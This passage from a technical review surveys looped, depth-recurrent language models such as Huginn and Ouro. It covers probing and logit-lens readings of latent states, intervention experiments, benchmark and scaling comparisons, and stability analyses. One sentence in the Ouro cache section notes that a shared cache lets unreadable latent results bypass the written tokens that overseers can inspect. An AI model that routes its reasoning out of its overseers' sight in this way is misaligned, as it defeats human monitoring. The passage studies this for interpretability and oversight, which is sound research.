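Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, studied how Huginn's scores for the options in multiple-choice questions changed over 32 loops. Later loops could still change the scores after the answer had settled, either by raising every option's score together or by increasing the winner's lead. Such changes do not necessarily mean that the model is still reasoning.

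### Reading the states as words

Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, searched Huginn's hidden states for the intermediate results of arithmetic problems. They used two methods to turn a state s into a score z for every token in the vocabulary:

Logit lens: z = norm(s) × W

Coda lens: z = norm(C(norm(s))) × W

Here W is the matrix the model uses to score output tokens, C is the coda, and norm rescales a vector. The logit lens directly converts the state to words, as if the model produced its output at that point. The coda lens first runs the state through the two coda layers, as Huginn does after its final loop.

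The two methods gave very different results for the same state. On simple arithmetic questions, the logit lens decoded the output of the fourth layer in the block as unrelated words such as "unity" and "friendships", while the coda lens decoded it as digits. For the first layer, the logit lens produced digits and the coda lens produced words such as "answer" and "clarification". A researcher using only one method could have concluded that a layer held no numbers when the other method found them.

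For the main experiment, Lu and colleagues chose the layer where each method worked best. They gave Huginn questions such as 2 × 3 + 1, along with example answers without working, and ran it for 16 loops. If the model worked step by step, as in a written solution, it would compute 6 and then 7, so the token "6" should climb the ranking of likely tokens first, and "7" in a later loop.

Huginn answered only 19 percent of the 2,000 arithmetic questions correctly. Lu and colleagues selected 67 of the correctly answered questions in which the intermediate and final results were different single digits. On average, both results rose quickly in rank over the first few loops, and the final result generally ranked above the intermediate one. But in most examples the two results swapped places at around the sixth loop, which might mean the model revised its answer using the intermediate result. The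 researchers did not investigate this further and concluded that there was little evidence of a latent chain of thought.

They also measured how well Huginn solved GSM8K problems without written reasoning.

| Loops | GSM8K problems solved without written reasoning |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% |
| 8 | 4.5% |
| 16 | 4.8% |
| 32 | 4.9% |
| 64 | 4.7% |
| 128 | 4.9% |
| 256 | 4.6% |

With written reasoning, Huginn solved 24.9 percent of the problems under strict marking of the answer format and 38.1 percent under lenient marking. Its best score without written reasoning was close to the 5.2 percent of the ordinary 6-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier, although that model had been specially trained to answer immediately. An effective depth of 132 layers or more did not make Huginn unusually good at solving these problems without written reasoning.

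In a comment on Arike's review *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (2025), the blogger nostalgebraist asked whether latent and written reasoning are substitutes or complements. On GSM8K, Huginn's loops look more like a complement, because they help a great deal when the model writes out its steps and very little when it doesn't. The loops may mainly improve each written step. However, part of the gain from one loop to 32 must come from basic language ability, since Huginn with one loop scored close to chance on most benchmarks.

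### What a failed reading leaves open

The arithmetic experiment counts against one account, in which Huginn works out the intermediate result, represents it much as it would represent an output token, and computes the final result in a later loop. Huginn could still compute both steps in another way. Lu and colleagues read only the last token position, but the model could have computed 2 × 3 at an earlier position and stored it there. Both steps might also fit inside a single loop, since each loop contains four layers. Huginn may also have memorised answers to some of these short problems.

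A value can also be present at the last position without being readable by a standard probe. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed this with two looped and two ordinary language models, though not with Huginn. He made ten versions of each maths question, changing only the last digit of one number. At the end of the prompt, a standard probe identified that digit only 12 to 27 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. He then subtracted the average state of the ten versions, which removed everything they had in common. After that, a probe could identify the digit 79 to 88 percent of the time on average in three of the models, and more often still in the fourth. The digit was only copied from the question.

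Successful readings can also mislead. In the same experiments, even an irrelevant number or the name of a colour left a trace at the end of the prompt, so a probe that seems to find a computed result may be picking up the numbers that determine it. In another of Merin's tests, an ordinary model was asked for the capital of the country containing a given city. The country was readable at the last token with at least 92 percent accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole state at that position did not change the answer, because the model was using the country at an earlier position.

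An informal project published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, used similar reading methods and reached a more hopeful conclusion about Huginn. Its author saw decoded answers change from wrong to right over successive loops. This shows that the prediction improved, but that would happen whether or not the model was working through a chain of steps.

*The Ignition Index* (2026) reports that the accuracy of probes on Huginn can jump from one loop to the next. One of its examples is a probe for whether a word such as "this" or "these" agrees with its noun. Because agreement is a matter of grammar, a jump in accuracy doesn't necessarily mark a step in reasoning.

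### Changing the states

To find out whether Huginn uses what researchers can read in its states, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, both read and altered them. Their method estimates how a small change in the state at one layer affects the state at a later one. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages of text:

J = average of ∂h(later) / ∂h(earlier)

Multiplying an earlier state by J estimates its contribution to the later state, and the model's output matrix can convert that estimate into words. On Huginn, the method worked only over about two loops, so the researchers calculated separate versions of J for different parts of the run.

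Huginn ran 16 loops on the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is". "Tokyo" was the top-ranked word in the second and third loops and could still be read from the state in every later loop. By the end of the third loop, the state had passed through no more than 14 layers, so the answer did not depend on a chain of steps spanning all 16 loops.

Two further experiments tested whether Huginn stored such answers in its state or recomputed them. In one, Wang and Reid removed the repeated input from the eighth loop onwards. The typical rank of the correct answer fell from 11 to 2,749 within one loop, and then to about 40,000, no better than chance. This result is not conclusive, because Huginn had never trained without the repeated input, so removing it may have made the block malfunction.

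The other experiment avoids that problem. Partway through the loops, Wang and Reid replaced the repeated input with the input from a prompt that differed by one word. Huginn switched to the answer for the new prompt in all 30 trials, even when the change came at loop 12 of 16. The old answer faded within about two loops, and the new one came close to the top of the ranking within about four. On these prompts, Huginn could find an answer in the last few loops without the results of the first twelve. The experiment does not rule out longer chains on harder problems, but it suggests the model spends many of its loops recomputing an answer it has already found.

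The concepts that the method finds affect Huginn's answers. At each point near the end of the run, the researchers removed the ten word-related directions that best described the state, and none of 28 previously correct answers stayed correct. When they removed ten random word-related directions instead, as a control, at least 87 percent of answers stayed correct.

Wang and Reid replaced the intermediate concept in two-hop questions, as Lindsey and colleagues did when they replaced Texas with California, and checked whether the answer changed to match. It did in 6 percent of cases in Huginn and 52 percent in Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary model with 64 layers. The two models are almost equally deep, since Huginn has an effective depth of 68 at 16 loops.

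Part of the gap arises because Huginn is worse at two-hop questions. With their states unchanged, Huginn answered 28 percent of them correctly and Qwen answered 63 percent. When Wang and Reid asked which currency "the boot-shaped country" used before 2002, Huginn answered the euro, and "Italy" was almost absent from its states. The test may also have put Huginn at a disadvantage, because the swap worked only near the end of the run, when the model had few loops left to compute a new answer and each loop still received the original question.

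On this evidence, Huginn is a weak stand-in for a large model's two-hop reasoning, even though it matches the ordinary model in depth. Qwen has nearly eight times as many parameters and was trained differently, so the comparison does not show that looping causes the difference.

Huginn's states are also easier to read than those of an ordinary model. At any point in the loops, converting the states directly into words gave the token that the model went on to write at 15 to 25 percent of positions, compared with at most 9 percent in the middle layers of Qwen. Wang and Reid suggest that training with random loop counts caused this, because the model had to be able to produce an answer after almost any loop. Ordinary models are not trained this way, so a method that can read Huginn's intermediate states may miss the same information in a large ordinary model.

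## Ouro: looping at the scale of modern pretraining

Huginn trained on 0.8 trillion tokens, a small amount for a language model in 2025, and scored lower than ordinary models on tests of knowledge. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Ouro, two looped models trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. They match ordinary models two to three times their size on many benchmarks, and controlled experiments suggest that loops help a model combine facts but not store more of them. However, looping improves text prediction much less than adding layers does, and running more loops than the model used in training usually makes its answers worse.

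### Design and training

The smaller Ouro model has 1.4 billion parameters in 24 layers, and the larger has 2.6 billion in 48. Unlike Huginn, they have no prelude or coda. The whole stack runs four times, for an effective depth of 96 or 192, and the input enters only before the first loop. Training began with eight loops, but the prediction error kept spiking, so the researchers switched to four after 3 trillion tokens. At that point they also created the larger model by duplicating the smaller one's layers and training it further.

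Ouro makes a prediction after every loop. A small added component, the exit gate, reads the hidden state after loop t and outputs a probability λₜ of stopping there. The probability that the model first stops after loop t is

pₜ = λₜ × (1 − λ₁) × … × (1 − λₜ₋₁)

and the last loop receives whatever probability remains. If the gate outputs 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5 after the first three loops, the four stopping probabilities are 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

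For each token, training minimises

loss = Σ pₜℓₜ − β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here ℓₜ is the prediction error after loop t, so in the example the second loop's error counts twice as much as any other. H(p) is the entropy of the stopping probabilities, which is highest when all four are equal. Without this term, training would favour the last loop more and more. Later loops tend to predict slightly better, so the gate would shift probability towards them, and they would then receive more of the training signal and improve further. The entropy term lowers the loss when the gate spreads its probabilities, but only by up to about 0.07 at β = 0.05, the value for most of training.

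In a second stage, the researchers froze the language model and trained only the gate, using the measured change in error from each loop. The target probability of continuing is close to 1 when another loop clearly helps and about 0.44 when it doesn't help. A user then sets a threshold, and the model stops once the accumulated stopping probability reaches it. With a threshold of 0.5, the example above would stop after the second loop. On MMLU, the exam benchmark, the model scored about 66 percent with this gate, using an average of 2.5 loops, against 67 percent with all four. A simpler rule, which stops when the hidden state barely changes, scored within one or two points of the gate.

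Four loops also need four times as much attention cache. Zhu and colleagues found that keeping only the fourth loop's cache while the model wrote its answer barely changed its score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths (78.85 percent, down from 78.92). Keeping only the first loop's cache cut the score to 18.73 percent. Normally each loop reads only what the same loop stored at earlier tokens. With a single shared cache, the first loop at a new token reads what the fourth loop stored at earlier tokens. This matters for oversight because unreadable results can then pass from late computation back to early computation. In an ordinary transformer, late results can reach early computation only through the written token.

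### Matching larger models

The table compares Ouro with ordinary models from the Qwen3 (Alibaba) and Gemma 3 (Google) families, all before any fine-tuning for chat or reasoning. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and MATH500 is a set of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Ouro 1.4B | Qwen3 4B | Ouro 2.6B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
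| MMLU | 67.4% | 73.2% | 74.6% | 76.6% | 72.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48.6% | 51.4% | 55.7% | 53.7% | 49.2% |
| BBH | 71.0% | 71.0% | 80.5% | 77.7% | 78.4% |
| GSM8K | 78.9% | 72.9% | 81.6% | 83.1% | 77.2% |
| MATH500 | 82.4% | 59.6% | 90.9% | 62.3% | 83.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4% | 77.4% | 78.7% | 84.8% | 46.3% |

Four passes through the smaller Ouro model take about as much computation per token as one pass through an ordinary 5-billion-parameter model, so one would expect it to perform about as well as the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3, and it does. But Ouro reached this level with about a fifth of the 36 trillion training tokens that Qwen3 used.

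The training text differed in content as well as amount. Ouro's last 300 billion tokens included many high-quality questions with answers, some with written reasoning, which may explain part of its large lead on MATH500. Scores on that test depend on more than size, since a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 68.6 percent, above the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. Zhu and colleagues did not train an ordinary model on Ouro's text at this scale, so we cannot tell from the table how much the loops contributed.

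Ouro also has fine-tuned "Thinking" versions, which write out long solutions. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the larger one averaged 64.7 percent, between the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 (61.3 percent) and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 (73.0 percent). These scores reflect both written and latent reasoning.

### Past the fourth loop

Ouro can run for more loops than it did in training, though this rarely helps.

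| Model and test | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops | 5 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B, MMLU | 41.2% | 60.4% | 66.7% | 67.5% | 66.6% | 64.5% |
| 2.6B, MMLU | 51.6% | 67.6% | 73.6% | 74.6% | 74.4% | 72.2% |
| 1.4B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 2.2% | 59.7% | 70.7% | 71.6% | 72.3% | 66.8% |
| 2.6B Thinking, OlympiadBench | 19.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 76.4% | 71.9% | 39.3% |
| 2.6B Thinking, AIME 2024 | 3.0% | 52.0% | 70.3% | 64.7% | 57.0% | 39.0% |

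The second loop brings most of the improvement, and the fourth adds about a point or less on most of these tests. Beyond four loops, scores on multiple-choice questions decline slowly, while the larger Thinking model loses about half its score on OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems. Small errors have more chances to accumulate in a long written solution, which may explain the difference.

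### Storing facts and using them

Zhu and colleagues used small networks trained from scratch to find out what looping improves. In the first experiment, the networks memorised invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people. Each biography gave a person's gender, birth date, university, major and employer. Because these details were random, the researchers could calculate how many bits of information a network had to store to predict them. They compared networks with 1 million to 40 million parameters that ran their layers once or four times.

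Looped and ordinary models both stored about 2 bits of facts per parameter. At that rate, a 1.4-billion-parameter model can hold at most about 2.8 billion bits, however many times it loops. An ordinary model with four times as many layers could hold roughly four times as much.

The second experiment required little storage but many dependent steps. The networks had to evaluate expressions such as "+ × 5 7 4", in which each operator comes before the numbers it applies to. This one means (5 × 7) + 4, which is 39. The networks had to answer immediately with the remainder after division by 23, which here is 16. The only facts they needed were the results of single operations on the numbers from 0 to 22. The table shows accuracy on the longest expressions in each of three versions of the task.

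| Network | 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
| 2 layers, 6 loops | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 layers | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 layers, 4 loops | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 layers | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 layers, 2 loops | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 layers | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

Looping always beat running the same layers once. On the longest expressions, three layers looped four times also did far better than 12 separate layers. A network with separate layers can compute anything that a looped one of the same width and depth can, so the 12-layer network's low score reflects what it learned within the training budget. Six layers looped twice had no advantage over the 12 separate layers, so the benefit seems to come from repeating a small block several times.

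The third experiment required both storage and manipulation, using three-hop questions about invented people similar to the questions Yao and colleagues used. Zhu and colleagues trained a six-layer network with one, two or four loops on between 2.5 and 25 percent of all possible questions, and tested it on the rest. Networks with more loops needed fewer training questions. When trained on 120,000 questions, or 15 percent of the total, they also learned faster and reached higher accuracy.

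Zhu and colleagues suggest that a model with separate layers has to learn the same lookup procedure several times, while a looped block learns it once. This fits the finding from smaller networks that looping lets a model use one stored copy of a fact at every step.

They also prove that a looped layer can chain facts, some stored in its weights and others given in the prompt, using a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the longest chain. So the doubling method can work on stored facts, at least in theory. But the construction needs a hidden state twice as wide as the number of entities, so a state as wide as Ouro's (2,048 numbers) would cover only 1,024 entities. It also lets every position read every other, which Ouro's attention does not allow.

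### Do later loops change the answer?

Extra loops might only increase the model's confidence in an answer it has already reached. Zhu and colleagues tested this on 1,000 pairs of questions from Quora, many of them ambiguous. The task was to classify whether the two questions in a pair, such as "How do we prepare for Union Public Service Commission?" and "How do I prepare for civil service?", mean the same thing.

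The smaller Ouro model's answer after two loops matched its answer after three for 55.1 percent of the pairs, but matched its answer after four for only 36.1 percent. From the fourth loop onwards, consecutive loops agreed almost completely. Probes on the state at the end of one loop could not reliably predict the answer after the next, although the answer became readable early within each loop. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, by contrast, a probe could predict the final answer almost perfectly before the model had written any reasoning.

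Later loops do more than confirm the answer. With only two possible answers, unrelated guesses split evenly between yes and no would agree half the time, so 36.1 percent agreement means that the model reversed most of its earlier answers. Zhu and colleagues treat these changes as evidence of a faithful reasoning process, in which the intermediate states lead to the final decision. But the changes could also have come from a model that leaned towards "yes" after two loops and "no" after four, so the figures do not establish that it was reasoning about each pair. The paper does not report whether the changes made the answers more accurate.

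The comparison with Qwen is also uneven, because Ouro's loops run within one forward pass, while Qwen's chain of thought is written out. Ouro's second loop ends halfway through its effective depth, so the middle layers of an ordinary model would be a closer comparison. The test was also purely observational. Zhu and colleagues write that they could not manipulate the latent reasoning, but researchers have since replaced hidden states between loops in other looped models, including Huginn. The same experiment on Ouro would show whether an early state affects the final answer.

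### Twelve layers run twice

The large-scale comparisons with Qwen3 and Gemma 3 don't show how an equally deep ordinary model would perform if trained on the same text. Saunshi and colleagues made that comparison in 2024 with smaller language models. Their baseline was an ordinary 24-layer model with 1 billion parameters, trained on 250 billion tokens. They compared it with models that had fewer layers, either run once or looped to an effective depth of 24 layers. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Closed-book questions test memory, while open-book questions come with a passage that contains the answer.

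| Model | Perplexity | Closed-book | Open-book | Maths word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 layers | 8.16 | 8.2% | 26.9% | 26.7% | 35.7% |
| 12 layers, 2 loops | 7.90 | 9.3% | 30.8% | 34.3% | 51.2% |
| 4-4-4, 4 loops | 7.81 | 11.0% | 32.3% | 28.3% | 56.5% |
| 4 layers, 6 loops | 8.79 | 6.7% | 26.2% | 24.8% | 56.9% |
| 24 layers | 7.40 | 11.2% | 33.9% | 29.3% | 47.5% |

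With 12 layers looped twice, the model closed only about a third of the perplexity gap between the ordinary 12-layer and 24-layer models, but it beat the 24-layer model by five points on maths word problems. Looping seems to be able to improve maths more than adding layers does, but the result depends on how the model loops. The 4-4-4 model, which loops only its middle four layers as Huginn does, predicted text better than the model that looped all its layers, but scored slightly below the 24-layer baseline on the maths problems.

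The advantage on reasoning primitives is more consistent. These are short puzzles such as "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?", where the answer is 2. Every looped model beat the 24-layer baseline on them, including the one with a sixth as many layers. When Saunshi and colleagues varied the depth from 4 to 48, accuracy rose roughly with its logarithm:

accuracy = α × log(depth) + β

Adding depth by looping gave a slope α 1.19 times as large as adding new layers did. Doubling the depth therefore produced about a fifth more improvement on these puzzles with loops than with new layers.

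An ordinary model can gain some of the same advantage if its blocks of layers are trained to be nearly identical. Saunshi and colleagues did this in a model of 24 separate layers, using a penalty that pushed the weights of each four-layer block towards those of the next. Perplexity hardly changed, at 7.38, but the score on maths word problems rose from 29.3 to 36.4 percent and on reasoning primitives from 47.5 to 57.2 percent. Standard training did not produce enough repetition to bring these gains. This weakens the case for using a looped model as a proxy, since its repetition may give it a strength that an ordinary model of the same depth lacks.

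### What a loop is worth in layers

The exponent that Schwethelm and colleagues measured, φ = 0.46, puts a price on replacing layers with loops. Take an ordinary 20-layer model with 1 billion parameters. A 2-4-2 looped model with four loops has the same width and the same effective depth, but only 8 layers of weights and about 410 million parameters. Its recurrent block counts as

4^0.46 ≈ 1.89 blocks, or 1.89 × 4 ≈ 7.6 layers

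Adding the four layers of the prelude and coda gives 11.6 layers, or 58 percent of 20. The looped model should therefore predict text about as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, while needing as much training compute as an ordinary model with 1 billion. The three extra passes through the block add 12 layers of computation but replace only about 3.6 separate layers.

How well an extra loop substitutes for a new block depends on the task. When Schwethelm and colleagues fitted the same formula to the error on benchmark answers, the exponent φ was 0.58 for factual questions without a passage and 0.71 for reading comprehension. With parallel channels between loops, φ rose to 0.80 and 0.94 respectively, so an extra loop in that design helped reading comprehension almost as much as a new block. They could not fit a reliable exponent for maths word problems or reasoning primitives.

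They also trained a larger pair of models on 47 billion tokens, an ordinary one with 1.14 billion parameters and a four-loop one with 464 million. The looped model's error was 0.081 higher on factual questions, 0.050 higher on reading comprehension and 0.028 higher on maths word problems, but 0.005 lower on reasoning primitives. Saunshi and colleagues' results would suggest this ordering of the gaps, although the looped model still did worse on mathematics. They trained each model only once, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance.

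Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, asked a different question. Schwethelm and colleagues kept the depth and computation fixed and removed parameters, while Prairie and colleagues kept the number of parameters fixed and asked how to spend more computation. A developer can either train on more text or run more loops per token. In models with 140 million and 370 million parameters, the best choice was to increase both:

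best number of loops ∝ C^0.40

best number of tokens ∝ C^0.78

where C is the amount of training computation. Ten times as much computation thus calls for about 2.5 times as many loops and six times as many tokens. (These multiply to more than ten because only the middle third of the layers loops.) At the largest budget for each model size, the looped models scored one to two points higher on a set of benchmarks called Core than models that spent everything on more text. At the smallest budget, the models without loops did slightly better.

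These exponents do not contradict φ = 0.46. When memory limits the number of parameters, loops can be the best use of extra computation, even if new layers would help more without that limit. *Parcae* also includes an example of loops helping less than new layers. Its looped model with 770 million parameters scored 25.1 on Core, almost level with the 25.5 of an ordinary model with 1.3 billion. But the looped model ran its middle layers eight times, which took roughly twice as much computation per token as the larger model, and its perplexity was still worse, at 12.49 against 11.95.

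### Saturation and collapse

These measurements come from models that used the same number of loops in training and testing, or close to it. Prairie and colleagues also ran trained models for longer. The prediction error L after T loops followed

L(T) = L∞ + Z × e^(−zT/μ)

where μ is the average number of loops in training and the other letters are fitted constants. The error levels off near T = μ. Further loops do little harm, but they add almost nothing, so training largely fixes how many loops a model can use.

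Other models do get worse. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) studied the cause in one-layer looped networks that they trained to add four-digit numbers (*Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*). When the layer rescaled only the input to each calculation, the hidden state grew with every loop until accuracy collapsed. Rescaling the running state itself kept it bounded, but it could settle at a fixed point that gave wrong answers.

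A method called STARS fine-tunes the smaller Ouro model with a penalty that makes small disturbances to the state shrink from one loop to the next, and it varies the number of loops during training.

| Ouro 1.4B on GSM8K | 2 loops | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9% | 75.2% | 58.2% |
| Standard fine-tuning | 76.0% | 80.1% | 60.1% |
| STARS | 75.9% | 82.0% | 74.5% |

STARS prevented most of the collapse, but eight loops were still worse than four. On addition, the same method kept accuracy at 100 percent however many loops the network ran. A stable state preserves an answer the model has already reached, but it does not make extra loops useful.

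Training with more loops does not always help either. For *LoopCoder-v2*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a 7-billion-parameter programming model on 18 trillion tokens, with one to four loops. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks models to fix real software bugs, the versions scored 43.0, 64.4, 27.6 and 22.4 percent. The two-loop version did much better than the one-loop version, but the three- and four-loop versions did much worse. The average over ten benchmarks followed the same pattern less sharply, at 38.0, 46.5, 36.9 and 34.3 percent.

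However, unlike in a normal looped model, each position in this one receives the previous loop's state from the position before it rather than from itself. This lets different loops run at the same time. Yang, Guo and colleagues argue that the mismatch does about the same harm in every loop while the benefit of looping shrinks, so the harm soon outweighs the benefit. They did not train a version with normal loops for comparison, so the collapse at three loops may come from this design. The collapse is also hard to see in the model's predictions, which kept sharpening from loop to loop in the three- and four-loop versions even though these did worse on the benchmarks.

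### Do loops act like layers?

In general text prediction, loops do not fully replace new layers. Schwethelm and colleagues' exponent is well below 1, and Saunshi and colleagues' looped models closed less than half of the perplexity gap. The experiment with biographies suggests that this is partly because loops, unlike new layers, add no room for facts.

On reasoning tasks, loops come closer to matching layers, provided that the prompt contains the needed information and researchers train a separate model for each depth. Loops matched or beat layers on reasoning primitives in both sets of language models, and came fairly close on reading comprehension. The evidence on mathematics is mixed. The five-point advantage that Saunshi and colleagues found for loops disappeared when only the middle layers looped, and Schwethelm and colleagues found no reliable difference. Ouro's maths scores are high,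 but they are inconclusive without an ordinary model trained on the same text for comparison.

Ouro was not trained with a fifth loop, so adding one to the finished model is not comparable to training an ordinary model with 97 layers instead of 96. Ouro's single set of weights can stand in for models of different depths only up to four loops at best, and a decline in performance beyond that is not evidence of how a deeper ordinary model would perform.

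## Looped and ordinary models compared layer by layer

A looped model can match an ordinary one on benchmarks without working in the same way. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of model layer by layer in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*. In several looped models, they found that every loop repeats a sequence of processing stages also found in ordinary transformers. Most of these models also settled into a state that further loops barely changed, which makes it less clear in what sense the loops are steps of reasoning.

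### Stages of inference

The layers of an ordinary transformer do different work at different depths. Lad and colleagues called this pattern "stages of inference" in 2025, and Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues later described three stages. Early layers mix information between token positions. Middle layers build a representation of the text useful for many tasks, such as classification. The last layers refine the next-token prediction.

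Blayney and colleagues used a separate measurement for each stage. For mixing, they calculated how widely each position spreads its attention over the tokens it can read. In a text of T tokens,

mixing score = (1/(T − 1)) × Σ H(Aᵢ)/log i, for i = 2, …, T

where Aᵢ is the set of attention weights at position i and H is their entropy. A score of 0 means that every position reads a single token, and 1 means that every position reads all available tokens equally. A position that could read 16 tokens but divides its attention equally among four of them contributes log 4 / log 16, or 0.5.

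For the middle stage, they trained a probe at every layer to answer multiple-choice questions from the average hidden state. For the last stage, they converted each layer's hidden state directly into words with the logit lens, as Lu and colleagues did with Huginn, and checked how often the right answer scored highest.

They applied these measurements to Huginn and the smaller Ouro model, to one of Prairie and colleagues' Parcae models, and to a Llama model that other researchers had converted into a looped one.

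### A repeating cycle of states

Blayney and colleagues ran each model for 128 loops on grade-school maths problems and measured how far each layer's output was from its value in the final loop. In Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama, this distance shrank quickly. Ouro's state kept drifting and never reached a fixed point.

A settled model still changes its state within each loop. Suppose the block has layers A, B and C, and together they return a state x unchanged, so C(B(A(x))) = x. Layer A turns x into y, B turns y into z, and C turns z back into x. The next loop repeats this cycle, so each layer's output has its own fixed point from one loop to the next. Since each layer receives the same input in every loop, its attention pattern also stops changing between loops.

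Huginn's state does not always settle. Geiping and colleagues saw it circle or drift at some tokens. Blayney and colleagues found this behaviour at only about 0.02 percent of tokens in maths problems. The share rose to 0.14 percent when they added the long system prompt that Geiping and colleagues had used for their plots of circling states. These percentages depend on thresholds Blayney and colleagues chose by eye, but the behaviour was rare at every setting they tried.

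### The same stages in every loop

To compare looped and ordinary models, the researchers plotted each model's mixing score against relative depth and calculated the correlation between the two models' curves. A correlation of 1 would mean that mixing rises and falls at the same relative depths in both. They compared Parcae with a model of the same size trained to run its block once, and the other looped models with Llama 3.2 1B.

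| Looped model | Prelude-loop-coda | Repeats the input in every loop | Reaches a fixed point | Correlation with ordinary model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converted Llama | 4-6-4 | Yes | Yes | 0.89 |
| Parcae 770M | 6-6-6 | Yes | Yes | 0.81 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0-24-0 | No | No | 0.47 |
| Huginn | 2-4-2 | Yes | Yes | −0.24 |

The correlations are high partly because the curve for each loop includes the prelude and coda, which are outside the loop and make up 8 of the 14 layers in the converted Llama and 12 of the 18 in Parcae. Ouro's correlation is lower, but it comes entirely from looped layers.

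Ouro also provides the clearest evidence that a loop can repeat the whole sequence of stages. Within each loop, its mixing scores resemble those of a complete Llama model. The right answer becomes easier to decode towards the end of each loop and harder in the first layers of the next. Ouro seems to bring its state close to a next-word prediction at the end of each loop and then convert it back into a form it can process further. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) similarly reports that the similarity between Ouro's current and final states drops sharply at the start of each loop and recovers by the end.

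The larger Ouro model's block began as two copies of the smaller model's block. Blayney and colleagues found that each half still goes through the stages separately, so the model goes through them twice per loop, or eight times in its four loops. The stages therefore depend on how the layers were trained.

On this evidence, the smaller Ouro model behaves more like a 24-layer model run four times than like a 96-layer model. Csordás and colleagues' comparison of two Qwen models suggests that a deeper ordinary model stretches a single sequence of stages over more layers, whereas Ouro repeats the sequence. This difference makes Ouro a weaker stand-in for a deeper ordinary model on the mechanistic test, although a single loop may still resemble a shallower one. Ouro's loops are more like written reasoning, in which a model also reaches a word prediction and then starts again at the first layer.

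In the converted Llama, by contrast, the prelude carries out the first stages and the coda carries out the last, so the loop repeats only the middle stages and resembles extra middle layers. Whether a loop acts as another complete pass therefore depends on which layers the designers chose to repeat.

Huginn has no recognisable stages, which Blayney and colleagues attribute to how often it rescales its hidden state. Ordinary models develop a few extremely large values in the hidden state, which drive changes in attention between stages, and Huginn's rescaling prevents such values from forming. To test this explanation, they switched off the feed-forward network that produces the large values in the converted Llama, and the converted model's stages no longer matched those of the ordinary model. In Huginn, the probe's accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose over roughly the first ten loops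 and then levelled off, so the model improves its representation gradually.

These measurements describe only the general kind of work a layer does, so two layers with the same mixing score may compute different things. Sesodia and colleagues note that studies of this kind have not settled whether loops carry out a step-by-step algorithm, partly because ordinary text has no known correct intermediate states to compare with.

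### What makes a loop stable

Blayney and colleagues also tested how a model's design affects whether it settles to a fixed point, using untrained 12-layer looped networks. Most designs did when the input entered every loop, but none did when it entered only once. Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps was unstable either way. Block size mattered less, although some 16-layer networks began to oscillate.

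One way to understand the role of the repeated input is to write a loop as

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B e + R(xₜ, e)

where x is the hidden state, e is the repeated input, A and B are matrices, and R contains everything nonlinear. If A shrinks the state, the influence of earlier states fades. The relevant measure is A's spectral radius, the factor by which repeated multiplication by A eventually grows or shrinks a vector. In the converted models it is about 0.5. Ignoring R, only about a thousandth of the starting state would remain after ten loops. Without the repeated input, A simply copies the state, so nothing fades. This analysis does not apply to Huginn or Ouro, which rescale the state itself.

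In a controlled experiment, the researchers trained small Parcae models with A replaced by a single fixed number ρ. They used at most 16 loops in training and then ran the models for up to 128. With ρ = 0.25, the prediction error and the stages stayed steady. With ρ = 1, the state kept growing, the error rose past 16 loops, and the stages drifted. Ouro's stages also drift when it runs for more loops than in training, which may help explain why its benchmark scores decline.

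A more stable loop is not necessarily a better proxy for an ordinary model. Blayney and colleagues trained another set of small models with 4, 8 or 12 looped layers, always for four loops. Repeating stages emerged even though the models received a training signal only after the last loop. These stages matched those of an ordinary model most closely when the looped model had a prelude and coda but did not receive its input again in every loop. With the repeated input, the final loop became more like an ordinary model and the earlier loops less so. These models were trained on only 3.7 billion tokens, so larger ones may behave differently.

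Removing a component from a trained loop can give a misleading picture of what the component does. Ouro rescales its state at the end of every loop. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* reports that removing this step after training cut the larger Ouro model's accuracy on a yes-or-no logic task from 64 percent to zero at four loops. The model scored below the 50 percent expected from random guessing because it had stopped giving either of the allowed answers. However, small models trained without the rescaling did no worse than models trained with it, and did better at loop counts that differed from training. Ouro's accuracy therefore collapsed because the loop was changed after training, not because looped models generally need this step.

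### One set of weights, different computations

Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, found that loops can carry out different steps of reasoning even when they have the same weights and go through the same stages. They trained small networks that loop two layers to follow eight links from a starting node, with a training signal only for the final answer. The decoded prediction advanced about one node per loop on some walks and about two on others. Once a network reached the answer, it stayed there.

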